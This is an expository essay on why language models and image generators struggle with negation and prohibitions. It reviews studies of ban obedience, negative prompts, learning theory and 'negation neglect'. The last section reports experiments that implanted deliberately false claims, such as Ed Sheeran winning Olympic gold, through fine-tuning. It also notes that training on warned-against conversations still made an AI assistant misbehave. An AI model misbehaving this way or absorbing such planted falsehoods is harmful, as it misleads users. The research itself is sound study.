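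so the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings it could write. If "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have to share that total with even one other string, such as "Good morning", the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Logical truths raise a similar difficulty, since each of them should have probability 1 but only one string can. Asher and Bhar conclude that such models inevitably make logical errors, which they call strong hallucinations because no possible state of the world would make them reasonable.

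The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the probability that a model will write a sentence, while the rule about beliefs concerns the probability that the sentence is true. People seldom say "two is not three", but not because they doubt it. The proof about "every" relied on a similar confusion. When a model has to answer yes or no, its probabilities for the two answers can add up to almost exactly 1. In Asher and Bhar's own results, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, after training on question answering, made no mistakes on questions such as whether there was a red car, given the text "There was no red car". Asher and Bhar suggest that the models succeeded because the task left only two possible continuations.

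Their remedy is to calculate the effect of "not" outside the model. The model estimates the probability of the positive statement, and an added operator subtracts it from 1. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to Paris, Toulouse and Marseille as the capital of France. The operator then gives 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95 to the statements that the capital is *not* Paris, *not* Toulouse and *not* Marseille. These add up to 2, as they should, because more than one of the negative statements can be true.

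In one test, models had to complete a sentence and its negation. Before any extra training, RoBERTa-large gave the same word for both in 1,038 of 2,926 pairs. For example, a model might complete both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a" and its negation with "school". The operator reduced this number to 0, but that result was almost guaranteed because the operator reverses the order of the five most likely completions of the positive sentence.

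The tests of inference are more informative. A model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when either or both contain a negation. On two datasets, Llama2-7B scored 71 and 43 per cent without the operator, and 80 and 72 per cent with it. The paper's introduction gives the gains as 13 and 91 per cent. The first figure matches the relative increase from 71 to 80, but the increase from 43 to 72 in the paper's tables is 67 per cent, not 91.

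These gains also depended on human help, because Asher and Bhar marked by hand which part of each sentence the negation covered. For example, "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" denies that the man slept but not that he wore blue shoes. On the first dataset, when the operator started from correct answers about the positive sentences, it scored 94 per cent with these markings and 85 per cent when it applied "not" to the whole sentence.

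The operator is close to a software version of the compositional view. It needs no negated training examples, and it works for any statement the model can assign a probability to. Its remaining errors come from the model's positive judgements, mistakes about what "not" covers, or gaps in the hand-written inference rules. In the mushroom case, such a program would misapply the ban wherever it was wrong about what counts as a mushroom.

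### Understanding a ban and obeying it

A person on a diet can understand "no cake" and still eat cake. Similarly, a program may process "not" correctly and still produce what the user excluded, so tests of understanding don't measure obedience.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured obedience in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions. He gave it 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer and forbade that answer. For example, he asked for the capital of France and told the model not to use the word "Paris". He first measured how probable each forbidden word was without the ban, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban.

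When the word's original probability was below 0.2, 5 per cent of the answers broke the ban. When it was 0.8 or more, 44 per cent did. Rana fitted a curve to all 40,000 answers, in which the chance of a violation is

1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀)),

where *P*₀ is the original probability. This gives about 5 per cent for a word the model would never have used and 45 per cent for one it was certain to use. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

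Naming a word in order to forbid it can make it more probable. This happened in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or roughly one in six. The rate was 27 per cent where the model's top answer broke the ban and 13 per cent where it did not. The increase was typical of failures in which the word had been improbable to begin with. In 62 such cases, the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average, so the model might never have used the word if the prompt had not mentioned it.

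Most failures had a different cause. Among words with an original probability of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and only 0.19 when it did not. Rana points out that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because a word can't be the top answer if its probability has fallen to almost nothing.

Rana found that the model attended more to "Paris" than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. In the first version of his paper, Rana did not check how common his proposed causes of failure were among successes. That version contained other errors, and he reran every experiment for the corrected one.

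The difference between success and failure appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana replaced the internal state of one layer at a time with its state from a run without the ban. In prompts where the model had obeyed, replacing the last layer's state raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, so that state had carried the suppression. Replacing the early layers' states had no effect. In these cases the model had registered the instruction, and whether it obeyed depended on how strongly the final layers suppressed the word.

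Rana's prompts make two demands that often conflict. The model has to answer in exactly one English word, but it is forbidden to use the best one. A model that writes "Paris" may understand the ban and disobey it to give a correct answer. A request for a forest floor without mushrooms creates less conflict, since many good pictures satisfy it.

The text that follows a negated instruction can also affect whether a model obeys it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues placed different kinds of distracting text after an instruction not to mention something. They tested nine language models for a counterpart to what psychologists call ironic rebound, in which trying not to think of a thing brings it to mind. They found the strongest rebound after distractors related in meaning, while repetition helped the models suppress the word.

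The 44 per cent figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and is not an estimate of how often the strongest language models of 2026 break a stated ban. Rana chose this model because his experiments required access to its internal states, and he does not claim that other models behave the same way.

### Why image generators overlook "no"

Many image generators have a further weakness in their text encoder, the network that converts the user's prompt into numbers for the rest of the system. A common text encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its own caption similar numbers, and to give mismatched pictures and captions different ones.

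Captions usually mention what a picture shows and not what it lacks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know “No” Better*, searched two large collections used to train open versions of CLIP for the words "no", "not" and "without". At least one appeared in 0.93 per cent of the 2.08 billion captions in one collection and 0.75 per cent of the 1.38 billion in the other. Training also penalises an encoder little for ignoring these words. The word "desk" is enough to match "a desk without a lamp" to a picture of a desk rather than to pictures of dogs or beaches. And since "lamp" nearly always accompanies pictures of lamps, the encoder learns to treat the word itself as evidence of a lamp.

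Park and colleagues tried to repair this with better captions. A language model named an object that one would expect in a picture but its caption did not mention. After a second model checked that the object was absent from the picture, the language model added the absence to the caption. For example, it added "no car" to the end of "A man standing on the side of a road with bags of luggage". They fine-tuned CLIP on these captions and put its new text encoder into Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without retraining the generator. On ten prompts of the form "a realistic photo of a scene without" some object, the success rate rose from 20 to 94 per cent.

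This is good evidence that the encoder had been losing the "without", but ten prompts of one form are a narrow test. Park and colleagues also built a harder test with 440 descriptions, such as "a pizza with mushrooms and no greens". CLIP has to choose between two parts of a photograph, so it must connect "no" with the greens and not with the mushrooms. The version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses improved from 57 to 63 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

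On another negation benchmark, some of the improvement came from more training alone. The same version rose from 66.9 to 79.6 per cent with the new captions, but it also reached 74.9 per cent when Park and colleagues trained it on the same pictures with their original captions. A smaller version started at 71.0 per cent and scored 68.4 after training with the original captions and 80.2 after training with the new ones, so the added negations also helped.

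An older method avoids the need to understand "without" by using a language model to find the excluded object and delete it from the prompt, so that "a panda in a forest without flowers" becomes a panda and a forest. This method scored 100 per cent on the ten prompts. But it only stops the prompt from suggesting flowers, and a generator that tends to put flowers in forests may add them anyway. Even with the new encoder, generators still had trouble with "a city without buildings" and "a museum without exhibits", where the rest of the prompt implies the excluded object. Rana's model had the same trouble with highly probable words.

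### A negative prompt is a push and not a ban

A separate box for exclusions, like the one that takes "pepperoni" on Google Cloud's help page, removes the need to interpret "no". Many image generators process such a negative prompt through a technique called guidance. The generator starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a picture. At each step, it predicts one change for the main prompt, *p*, and another for the negative prompt, *n*. Guo and Du (2026), in *VSF*, give the usual formula for combining them, which in simplified notation is

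*n* + λ(*p* − *n*) = λ*p* − (λ − 1)*n*.

λ sets the strength of the guidance. If λ is 1, the negative prompt has no effect. If λ is 3, the generator takes three times the change for the main prompt and subtracts twice the change for the negative prompt.

Suppose, as a simplification, that one number measures how far each change moves the picture towards containing a mushroom. The number is 1 for the negative prompt "mushroom". If it is 0.5 for the main prompt "forest floor", the total is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −0.5, and the picture moves away from mushrooms. If it is 0.9 for "forest floor after rain", the total is 0.7, and a mushroom appears despite the negative prompt. The formula includes no test of whether the finished picture contains a mushroom.

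Subtracting the negative prompt affects a picture's probability differently from "not". According to Dong, Guo and colleagues in *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation*, the subtraction amounts to dividing that probability by *q*, the probability that the negative prompt applies to the picture. A ban in Asher and Bhar's sense would multiply it by 1 − *q* instead.

| Probability *q* that the picture shows a mushroom | Weight under subtraction, 1/*q* | Weight under a ban, 1 − *q* |
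|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |

Subtraction still allows a picture that certainly shows a mushroom. The generator is also much more likely to produce the last picture in the table than the one above it, although both almost certainly comply. Dong and colleagues add that the formula is valid only if the two prompts are independent, like "a blonde girl" and "glasses". It fails for a prompt such as "Mickey Mouse eats ice cream" with "Disney characters" excluded.

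Timing is also a problem. Guo and Du describe work by Ban and colleagues, who found that a negative prompt applied in the first steps can make the thing it names appear, and that it works better when it starts later. Fast generators, which need only one to eight steps, usually run without guidance, and adding it makes the image worse.

Guo and Du designed their own method for these fast generators. Each part of the emerging picture draws information from the words of both prompts, and the method reverses the sign of the information from the negative prompt. Parts that begin to resemble the excluded thing draw more from that prompt, so they are pushed away from it more strongly. The negative prompt still only pushes, so when Guo and Du asked for an abstract painting of a car and also entered "car" as the negative prompt, they got a half-cancelled, semi-abstract car, although the two prompts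 would contradict each other as commands.

OpenAI's o3 model generated 200 deliberately hard pairs of prompts for comparing the systems. The negative prompt usually names an essential part of the main subject, such as a bicycle's wheels. Another AI model judged whether each picture showed the subject and left out the excluded part.

| System | Left out the excluded part | Showed the subject |
|---|---|---|
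| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 97.8% |
| Guo and Du's method, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% |
| Nano Banana | 49.8% | 98.5% |
| Generate a picture, then edit the part out | 48.8% | 87.5% |
| Standard guidance | 30.0% | 100% |
| Fast generator without a negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-Image, negative prompt | 19.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen-Image, "negation" setting | 10.0% | 99.0% |

The last row, which appears to be for prompts that state the exclusion in words, has the worst results. GPT-4o did best but still drew the excluded part in about three in ten pictures. These figures exaggerate how often ordinary exclusions fail, since few users want a bicycle without wheels. Gautam and colleagues tested more ordinary requests, such as a desk without a lamp, and found clear failures much less often. GPT-4o's image generation and Nano Banana both date from 2025, and newer image systems may do better.

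For critical uses, Rana recommends filtering the output as well as instructing the model. An image service could check each picture with a program that recognises mushrooms, discard any picture in which it finds one, and try again. If the generator draws a mushroom in 30 per cent of its attempts, and the recogniser catches 95 per cent of those and never rejects a good picture, about 2 per cent of the delivered pictures will contain a mushroom. The recogniser only has to detect mushrooms, because the service applies the "not" by discarding the pictures that contain them.

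## Whether a prohibition is harder to convey by examples than a request

An image service that bans mushrooms and one that delivers only mushrooms could use the same mushroom recogniser, the first to discard mushroom pictures and the second to keep them. This suggests that "don't" adds little difficulty once a program can recognise mushrooms. Kripke's argument also applies to requests as well as prohibitions. If a user has asked for a mushroom 10,000 times, her record also fits the reading that she wanted mushrooms for those requests and a traffic cone for the next one.

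There are reasons to think examples convey a ban less easily than a request, but at least one author argues the reverse. The answer depends largely on which request the ban is compared with.

### Instructions that one picture can fulfil or break

Computer scientists make a related distinction when they check programs that may run for ever. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, the bad thing occurs at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and a run can still go on to satisfy it whatever has happened so far.

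If each generated picture is treated as a state, "never generate a mushroom" is a safety property and "generate a mushroom at some point" is a liveness property. One picture of a mushroom permanently fulfils the request or permanently breaks the ban. No finite number of pictures without a mushroom can permanently satisfy the ban, because the next picture could still break it.

The difference doesn't depend on whether the instruction contains the word "don't". Alpern and Schneider point out that a liveness property can't require that something always happens, only that it eventually happens. "Always include a mushroom" is therefore a safety property too, and one picture of an empty beach violates it.

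| Instruction for an endless series of pictures | Can one picture fulfil it? | Can one picture break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include a mushroom at some point | yes | no |
| Never include a mushroom | no | yes |
| Always include a mushroom | no | yes |
| Never stop including mushrooms now and then | no | no |

The last instruction contains a negation but is a liveness property, because a program that has drawn no mushrooms for years can always start drawing them again. Conversely, a positive request with a deadline can be a safety property. "Include a mushroom in one of the first ten pictures" is an example, since the request can no longer be met after ten pictures without a mushroom. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "draw forests without mushrooms until you draw a fox" bans mushrooms before the fox (safety)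 and requires a fox eventually (liveness).

This distinction, like the Borel hierarchy, concerns what an observer who already understands an instruction can check. It doesn't show that "never" is harder to learn than "always", because a learner gets information about one picture from each label, for both bans and requests.

Obeying a ban does not always require more information about a category than fulfilling a request. A program that can draw one fly agaric can fulfil "generate a mushroom" every time, even if it has no information about whether truffles count. Any mushroom at all would break a ban on mushrooms, but a program that draws only traffic cones obeys the ban without that information too. The boundary of the category matters equally when a user wants pictures close to it, such as forest floors without mushrooms, and when a user requests illustrations of every kind of mushroom.

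### Quine on complements

Most people can picture a typical mushroom, but nobody can picture a typical non-mushroom, because non-mushrooms such as a traffic cone and a beach at dusk have almost nothing else in common. Quine (1969) made a similar logical point in an essay on natural kinds, proposing that the complement of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. Goodman had called predicates such as "green" projectible because their instances support predictions about new cases, which instances of "grue" do not.

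He inferred this from Carl Hempel's paradox of the ravens. Boyce, in *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes*, derives the paradox from two plausible principles: a generalisation gains support from its instances, and whatever supports a statement also supports any logically equivalent one. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. Quine avoids this conclusion by denying that "non-black" and "non-raven" are projectible, so the leaf doesn't count as evidence.

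A teacher might try to convey the mushroom ban by showing only permitted pictures, such as a traffic cone, a beach and a bicycle. A learner that generalises by resemblance will expect other beaches to be permitted, but it will have learned very little about whether truffles or mushroom-shaped lamps are. A forbidden button mushroom and a forbidden chanterelle resemble each other, so they show much more clearly what else is forbidden. If Quine is right, a teacher conveys a ban mainly through forbidden pictures and conveys "always include a mushroom" mainly through permitted ones. The ban would then be harder to convey than the request, at least for a teacher who can show only permitted pictures.

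Quine made an exception for complements within a narrower kind, since "male human" and "non-male human" are both projectible. Forest floors with mushrooms and forest floors without them also form two fairly uniform groups. A user who asks for a forest floor without mushrooms therefore avoids most of the problem, as does a teacher who uses pairs of pictures that differ only in whether they include a mushroom.

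Hempel accepted that the leaf supports the claim about ravens. Boyce reports his view that this seems odd only because we already know a leaf isn't a raven. Someone who knew only that an object wasn't black, and then found that it was a leaf, would have ruled out a possible counterexample. The traffic cone can be useful in the same way. A learner that already suspects the ban is on fungi learns nothing from it, but a learner with no idea what the ban covers learns that the teacher doesn't forbid everything.

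*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), from the computer files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, recommends avoiding the problem. A baby presumably treats a black raven as evidence that all ravens are black, and can't formulate the sentence "all non-black things are non-ravens". The notes suggest giving a robot a similarly restricted language for its hypotheses, one that need not include that sentence. A program could learn the mushroom ban in the same way, with a category for mushrooms, a "forbidden" label to attach to it, and a default that permits everything else. It would then never have to generalise about non-mushrooms. The program would need this default, an inductive bias, before it saw any examples.

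### Swapping the labels

The case that prohibitions are harder to convey than requests is much weaker if the teacher can give examples of both what is permitted and what is forbidden. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 pictures labelled "mushroom" or "not mushroom". Changing "mushroom" to "forbidden" and "not mushroom" to "permitted" turns them into examples of a ban on mushrooms, and swapping the two new labels turns them into examples of "always include a mushroom". A learner that can do one task can do the other by reversing its answers, and will make mistakes on the same pictures.

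The counts don't change either, because every rule has exactly one reversed counterpart. Ten labels still leave 64 of the 65,536 rules for the sixteen pictures. The formula for random examples depends on the size of the hypothesis class, which stays the same when the rules are reversed.

But the class of rules the learner considers does have to change along with the labels. A learner that considers only bans of the form "forbid whatever has all of these features" can learn the mushroom ban from three labelled pictures. No number of labels will teach it "always include a mushroom", because that instruction permits the picture with all four features and every ban in its class forbids it. A learner with the reversed class, which considers only rules of the form "permit only what has all of these features", can learn the request but not the ban. So "not" can make a difference to a particular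 learner, but only because of the rules that learner can consider. Quine's point fits this, because it concerns learners for whom "mushroom" is a natural category and "non-mushroom" isn't.

### Examples of only one kind

Developers may have many pictures of one kind and none of the other. The sixteen pictures can illustrate this case, with the learner again considering only the 16 bans that list features.

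| Examples shown | Features listed by the bans that still fit | Pictures each ban forbids |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 permitted pictures | cap, stem | 4 (the right ban) |
| | cap, stem, gills | 2 |
| | cap, stem, spots | 2 |
| | cap, stem, gills, spots | 1 |
| All 4 forbidden pictures | cap, stem | 4 (the right ban) |
| | cap | 8 |
| | stem | 8 |
| | none | 16 |

Each set of examples is consistent with four bans. If the examples are the permitted pictures, the wrong bans are all too weak, and the weakest allows three of the four mushrooms. If they are the forbidden pictures, the wrong bans are all too strict, and one would stop a program from drawing anything.

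More examples of the same kind don't narrow the possible bans further. Two permitted pictures, one with everything but the cap and one with everything but the stem, leave four possible bans, the same four that all twelve permitted pictures leave. The forbidden picture with only a cap and a stem also leaves four, the same ones that all the forbidden pictures leave. Adding a single forbidden picture to the permitted set can identify the ban, while the forbidden set needs two permitted pictures.

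Requests can lead to the same errors, so negation isn't responsible for them. For any instruction, a permitted example can refute only rules that forbid too much, and a forbidden example can refute only rules that permit too much. If the teacher wants a mushroom in every picture and shows only the four permitted mushroom pictures, the learner can't exclude the overly weak rule that every picture is acceptable.

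A learner can compensate by always choosing the strictest ban that fits the permitted pictures. Once it has seen all twelve, this gives the right ban. But the learner treats every gap in the examples as deliberate. If the teacher happened to show only the eight pictures without a cap, the learner would conclude that caps are forbidden and never draw one unprompted.

### The claim that prohibitions are easier

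In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper with no new experiments, Cheng (2026) argues that prohibitions are easier to convey to language models than preferences. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers is better. Cheng holds that no finite set of such comparisons can fully capture what people want, because "better" combines accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the importance of each depends on the others and on who is asking. A model may instead learn a simpler behavior that tends to earn good ratings, such as agreeing with the user.

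According to Cheng, prohibitions are discrete, checkable, independent of one another and stable across contexts, so people could in principle list them all. Each new prohibition rules out some answers and never brings any back. He claims that after enough prohibitions, any remaining answer is approximately acceptable.

The finite list of prohibitions is less helpful than it sounds, because somebody still has to convey which cases each item covers. A learner can't work out from "Don't generate a mushroom" which pictures contain mushrooms. The same is true of Cheng's own examples, which include generating malware and revealing private information. "Private information" also depends on context, since a hospital may tell a patient things it must not tell her employer. And if short phrases are enough to make prohibitions finite, "be accurate" and "be brief" make requests finite too.

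Cheng bases the asymmetry on the difference between refuting and verifying a universal claim, on which Karl Popper's philosophy of science rests. For the mushroom ban, a counterexample refutes the claim "this program never draws mushrooms", which is about whether the program obeys the ban. But a learner working out which ban the teacher means can use both labels to refute hypotheses.

He adds that an "undesirable" label excludes a whole region of answers, while a "desirable" one only weakly indicates a single point. The sixteen pictures don't support this. The forbidden picture with only a cap and a stem eliminates 12 of the 16 bans and shows that four pictures are forbidden. The permitted picture with everything but the cap eliminates only eight bans, but it shows that eight pictures are permitted. If the learner considers all 65,536 rules, either label shows only whether the labeled picture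 itself is forbidden or permitted.

Cheng is right that adding bans can only shrink the set of acceptable answers, but the same is true of adding requirements. "Include a mushroom" and "include a tree" each rule out some pictures and allow no new ones. The contrast he describes is really between fixed constraints and comparisons, which can conflict with one another, and a positive instruction can be a fixed constraint. The answers that remain may still be bad, since a blank picture satisfies every ban on drawing something. Cheng concedes part of this, as he doesn't claim that prohibitions can secure helpfulness, creativity or the right tone.

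To support his thesis, Cheng cites a training method that penalises wrong answers without rewarding right ones, and that matched standard methods on mathematics problems. He argues that when training makes wrong answers less likely, probability moves to answers that the model's earlier learning had already made plausible. This is reasonable, but it means that the method's success depends on that earlier learning as well as on the prohibitions. Cheng also predicts that more capable models will write shorter and denser answers because they are better at leaving things out, but they could equally do so because they are better at choosing what to include.

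A weaker version of the thesis is easier to defend. If the program already draws good forest floors, someone who adds "no mushrooms" to a request doesn't have to describe a good picture, because the ban only has to change one thing about what the program draws.

### Obeying a ban without identifying it

So far the learner has had to find the right rule, but a program may be able to obey a ban without doing so. Suppose the only example it has seen is the permitted picture with everything but the cap. Only the eight bans that list the cap fit this example, and all eight permit every picture without a cap. The program can therefore draw the seven other pictures without a cap and be sure of obeying the ban, although it doesn't know which of the eight applies.

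*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves a much more general result. In the paper, a language is any set of strings of symbols. An adversary chooses an infinite language from a finite or infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings to a program one by one, so that each appears eventually. The program can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate, but it never sees a string labelled as outside the chosen language and is never told whether its own outputs are right. Gold had shown that programs often can't identify the language from such examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require only that, from some point on, everything the program produces is new and belongs to the language, and they prove that a program can do this for every such list.

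One example uses sequences of whole numbers with equal steps, some extending only upwards and others in both directions. If a program has seen 4 and 10, the step may be 6, 3, 2 or 1, and the sequence may or may not continue below 4. All the possible sequences contain 16, 22, 28 and so on, so the program can produce those numbers forever without error.

Sometimes the remaining candidates have no unseen member in common. Suppose the adversary may add any finite collection of stray numbers to an upward sequence. Everything seen so far could be stray, so no new number is certain to be right. The program can still take the two largest numbers it has seen and continue with the same gap. After 4, 10 and 1,000 it would guess 1,990, which may be wrong. But once all the stray numbers have appeared and the sequence has gone well past them, the two largest numbers will both belong to the sequence and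 every later guess will be right, although the program can't tell when this has happened.

The general method moves towards narrower candidate languages. At each step, the program considers one more language from the list. It looks for languages that contain all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. These languages are nested, and the program produces a new string from the narrowest one it has found. Eventually the examples rule out every language listed before the true one that doesn't contain all of it. From then on, the true language stays in the nested sequence, and any narrower language in the sequence lies inside it.

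Suppose the list of candidates begins with "everything is permitted", followed by "no mushrooms", "no mushrooms or truffles" and further bans, and that the user means "no mushrooms". Every permitted picture is consistent with "everything is permitted", so a program that keeps the first candidate that fits could go on drawing mushrooms forever. A program that follows Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method uses "no mushrooms" or something narrower from the second step on, so it obeys the ban even though it never learns for certain that the ban exists.

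For a finite list of candidate languages, a program can generate correctly after a fixed number of examples. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this number doesn't depend on which language is the true one or on the order of the examples. No such number exists for identifying the true language, even with just two candidates. If the candidates are "everything is permitted" and "no mushrooms", any number of pictures without a mushroom leaves both possible, but the program can safely draw traffic cones from the start.

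### The price in variety

Caution of this kind can make a program's output monotonous. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe that their method may produce strings from a smaller and smaller part of the true language, and they ask whether every method must lose variety in a similar way. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answer that this loss is unavoidable for most collections of languages.

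When the examples are random draws from the true language, a generator is *consistent* if the probability that it can produce anything invalid, or anything it has already seen, approaches 0 as the examples accumulate. It has *breadth* if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string approaches 1. A generator can be consistent for any countable list of languages, and its probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples. But if no learner can identify the languages in the limit from valid examples, no generator of a very broad type can have both. This type includes every system that writes one symbol or word at a time, as language models do.

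A generator with both properties can't exist for these collections, because it would make the language identifiable from valid examples alone, which is impossible. Once the generator can produce exactly the unseen valid strings, a learner can tell whether a new string is valid by checking whether the generator could produce it. These checks would supply the missing "forbidden" labels, and Gold's learner can identify the language when it has both kinds of label.

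Suppose a user gives a weaker ban, forbidding only mushrooms with more than *k* spots, where *k* can be any number, or permits all mushrooms. A program that never draws a mushroom obeys every one of these instructions, but its pictures are less varied than they could be. To draw all the permitted mushrooms and no others, it would have to learn the limit, if there is one. Permitted pictures can't establish that, because after a mushroom with seven spots the limit may be seven, or eight, or there may be none. Adding a forbidden mushroom with eight spots would show that the limit is seven.

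Kalavasis and colleagues also consider two weaker requirements. The generator may miss finitely many valid strings, or it may make some mistakes as long as its output is closer to the true language than to any other candidate. Neither helps if the generator must eventually stop changing what it can produce.

These results concern infinite languages and unlimited numbers of examples, so they don't show how quickly a real image generator will lose variety. They also don't apply to a finite list of rules such as the 16 bans, where a learner can identify the rule in the limit from permitted examples alone if it eventually sees all of them. The theorems do explain why a perfect record of obedience is weak evidence that a program has learned what a ban means, since a program that never draws fungi, forests or anything brown would have the same record.

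Kalavasis and colleagues report that adding forbidden examples, which are strings from outside the language, to the learner's input removes the conflict between consistency and breadth for every countable collection of languages. They suggest that feedback after a language model's main training can therefore reduce false statements without making its answers too uniform. The result assumes that the learner treats a forbidden example as evidence of where the language's boundary lies, and whether a neural network does so depends on how developers train it.

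## What models learn from training examples marked as forbidden or false

When the learners in these theorems receive a forbidden example, they discard every rule that permits it. A neural network has no such step built in. A developer can train a network on a forbidden example in two main ways. In imitation, she puts the example in a text with a label such as "do not write this" and trains the network to predict the whole text. With a penalty, she trains the network to make that output less likely.

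### Why imitation and penalty teach different things

Suppose a language model must complete "On the forest floor there was a" with "mushroom", "fern" or "log". It gives each word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the next word in a training text is "mushroom", training the model to imitate the text raises that word's score and lowers the others. Penalizing "mushroom" does the reverse. The table shows the effect of one large training step applied directly to the scores.

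| Next word | Before | After imitating "mushroom" | After penalising "mushroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 60% | 74.1% | 43.8% |
| fern | 30% | 18.4% | 44.1% |
| log | 10% | 7.5% | 12.0% |

Imitation still makes "mushroom" more likely when the label "never write the following sentence" comes before the sentence, because "mushroom" is still the next word. If *L* is the label and *C* the forbidden content, imitation raises the probability of *C* given *L*, whereas the developer wants the probability of *C* given an ordinary request to fall. The training text doesn't measure that second probability. It may fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how the network generalizes from one context to another, which is part of its inductive bias.

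A developer can lower the second probability directly by penalising mushrooms in answers to ordinary requests. Evidence that imitated labels fail therefore doesn't show that penalties fail.

### Training on documents that deny their own claims

In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported that imitated labels can fail almost completely, an effect they call negation neglect. They wrote six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that described it as true. They then warned, in several sentences at the start and end of every document, that the content was false and that nobody should believe it.

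The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large language model, on the documents for each claim. Each copy then answered 50 questions of four kinds, some of which tested whether it was only repeating the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
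| Training on documents without denials | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with denials | 88.6% |
| Documents with denials in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The denials removed only about 4 per cent of the effect of training. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same effect. The smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12 per cent to more than 97 per cent with every label tested, including notes that the claim was fiction or had a 3 per cent chance of being true.

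The last row of the table shows that the model could interpret the denials when it read them in a prompt. The failure therefore came from the training, not from an inability to process "this is false".

The wording of the denial strongly affected whether the model believed the claim. Mayne and colleagues wrote new documents that put the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The belief rate was then 0 per cent for the Sheeran claim and 7 per cent for the other claim they tested, that an invented man called Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim in open-ended answers but still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. After the researchers stopped training it to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

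Imitation explains much of this contrast. "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" is a true sentence, so a model that learns to write it has learned something correct. In the documents with denials at either end, most of the sentences the model learns to write are false. The successful documents worked because they were in effect permitted examples. Adding the true story, including the real winner's name, to the documents with denials helped less, leaving the belief rate at 39.9 per cent.

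### Two ways to fit the same documents

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true. To test this, they trained the smaller Qwen model on documents that both described and denied an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015. In the same training, they included 150 questions about the eruption, with answers that never supported the claim. The resulting model denied the eruption and still predicted the documents well. Its error on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the answers.

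This is an empirical case of underdetermination, because a model that accepts the claim and one that rejects it fit the documents equally well. When the researchers removed the extra answers and continued training on the documents, the belief rate rose quickly. They conclude that training can find the solution that rejects the claim but does not stay there. They don't know what causes the bias toward accepting the claim.

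In a small experiment outside the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim into the user's message, without training the model to predict that paragraph. They still trained the model on complete documents as its answers, but its belief in the claim didn't rise. Perhaps training doesn't make a model store a claim that it can copy from the message.

The effect extended to behaviour. The researchers trained models on conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, each beginning with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B then behaved badly about as often as it did after training without the warnings, especially on questions close to the training conversations. Not every model showed this effect. Ivanov, who commented on the results, puts the effect on behaviour at roughly 20 to 80 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for the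 main result on facts.

### Objections to the experiment

In an online discussion, one reader argued that if models ignored such labels, they would think Harry Potter was real. The researchers replied that many documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so the effect of any single label is hard to isolate. In another experiment, not included in the paper, they mixed equal parts of documents supporting a claim and documents that put the negation inside the claim. One of the researchers recalled that the belief rate ended near 0 per cent for the least plausible claims.

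A related objection is that the training was unusually narrow. During a model's main training, a false claim about the Olympics appears alongside many true documents about the same race. A model that repeated the claim in every context would predict those documents badly, so it has to learn when the claim applies. Fine-tuning on one claim removes most of the need to learn this. The researchers agreed that broader training might teach a model how such labels work, but a small test had given mixed or negative results. They had also trained only a small set of added numbers, leaving the original network fixed. The result held for different sizes of that set, but they had not tried training the whole network.

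Emphatic denial can't explain why the position of the denial makes such a difference to what the model learns. Some readers thought the model might be responding sensibly, because people rarely deny a claim at length unless somebody believes it. This might justify some suspicion that the claim is true, but the same reasoning would apply just as much to "Ed Sheeran did not win", which the model learned correctly.

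Others compared the effect with the human tendency to find repeated statements more believable. The researchers replied that, as far as they knew, such labels cancel that tendency in people, but they were unsure whether studies had covered long-term effects.

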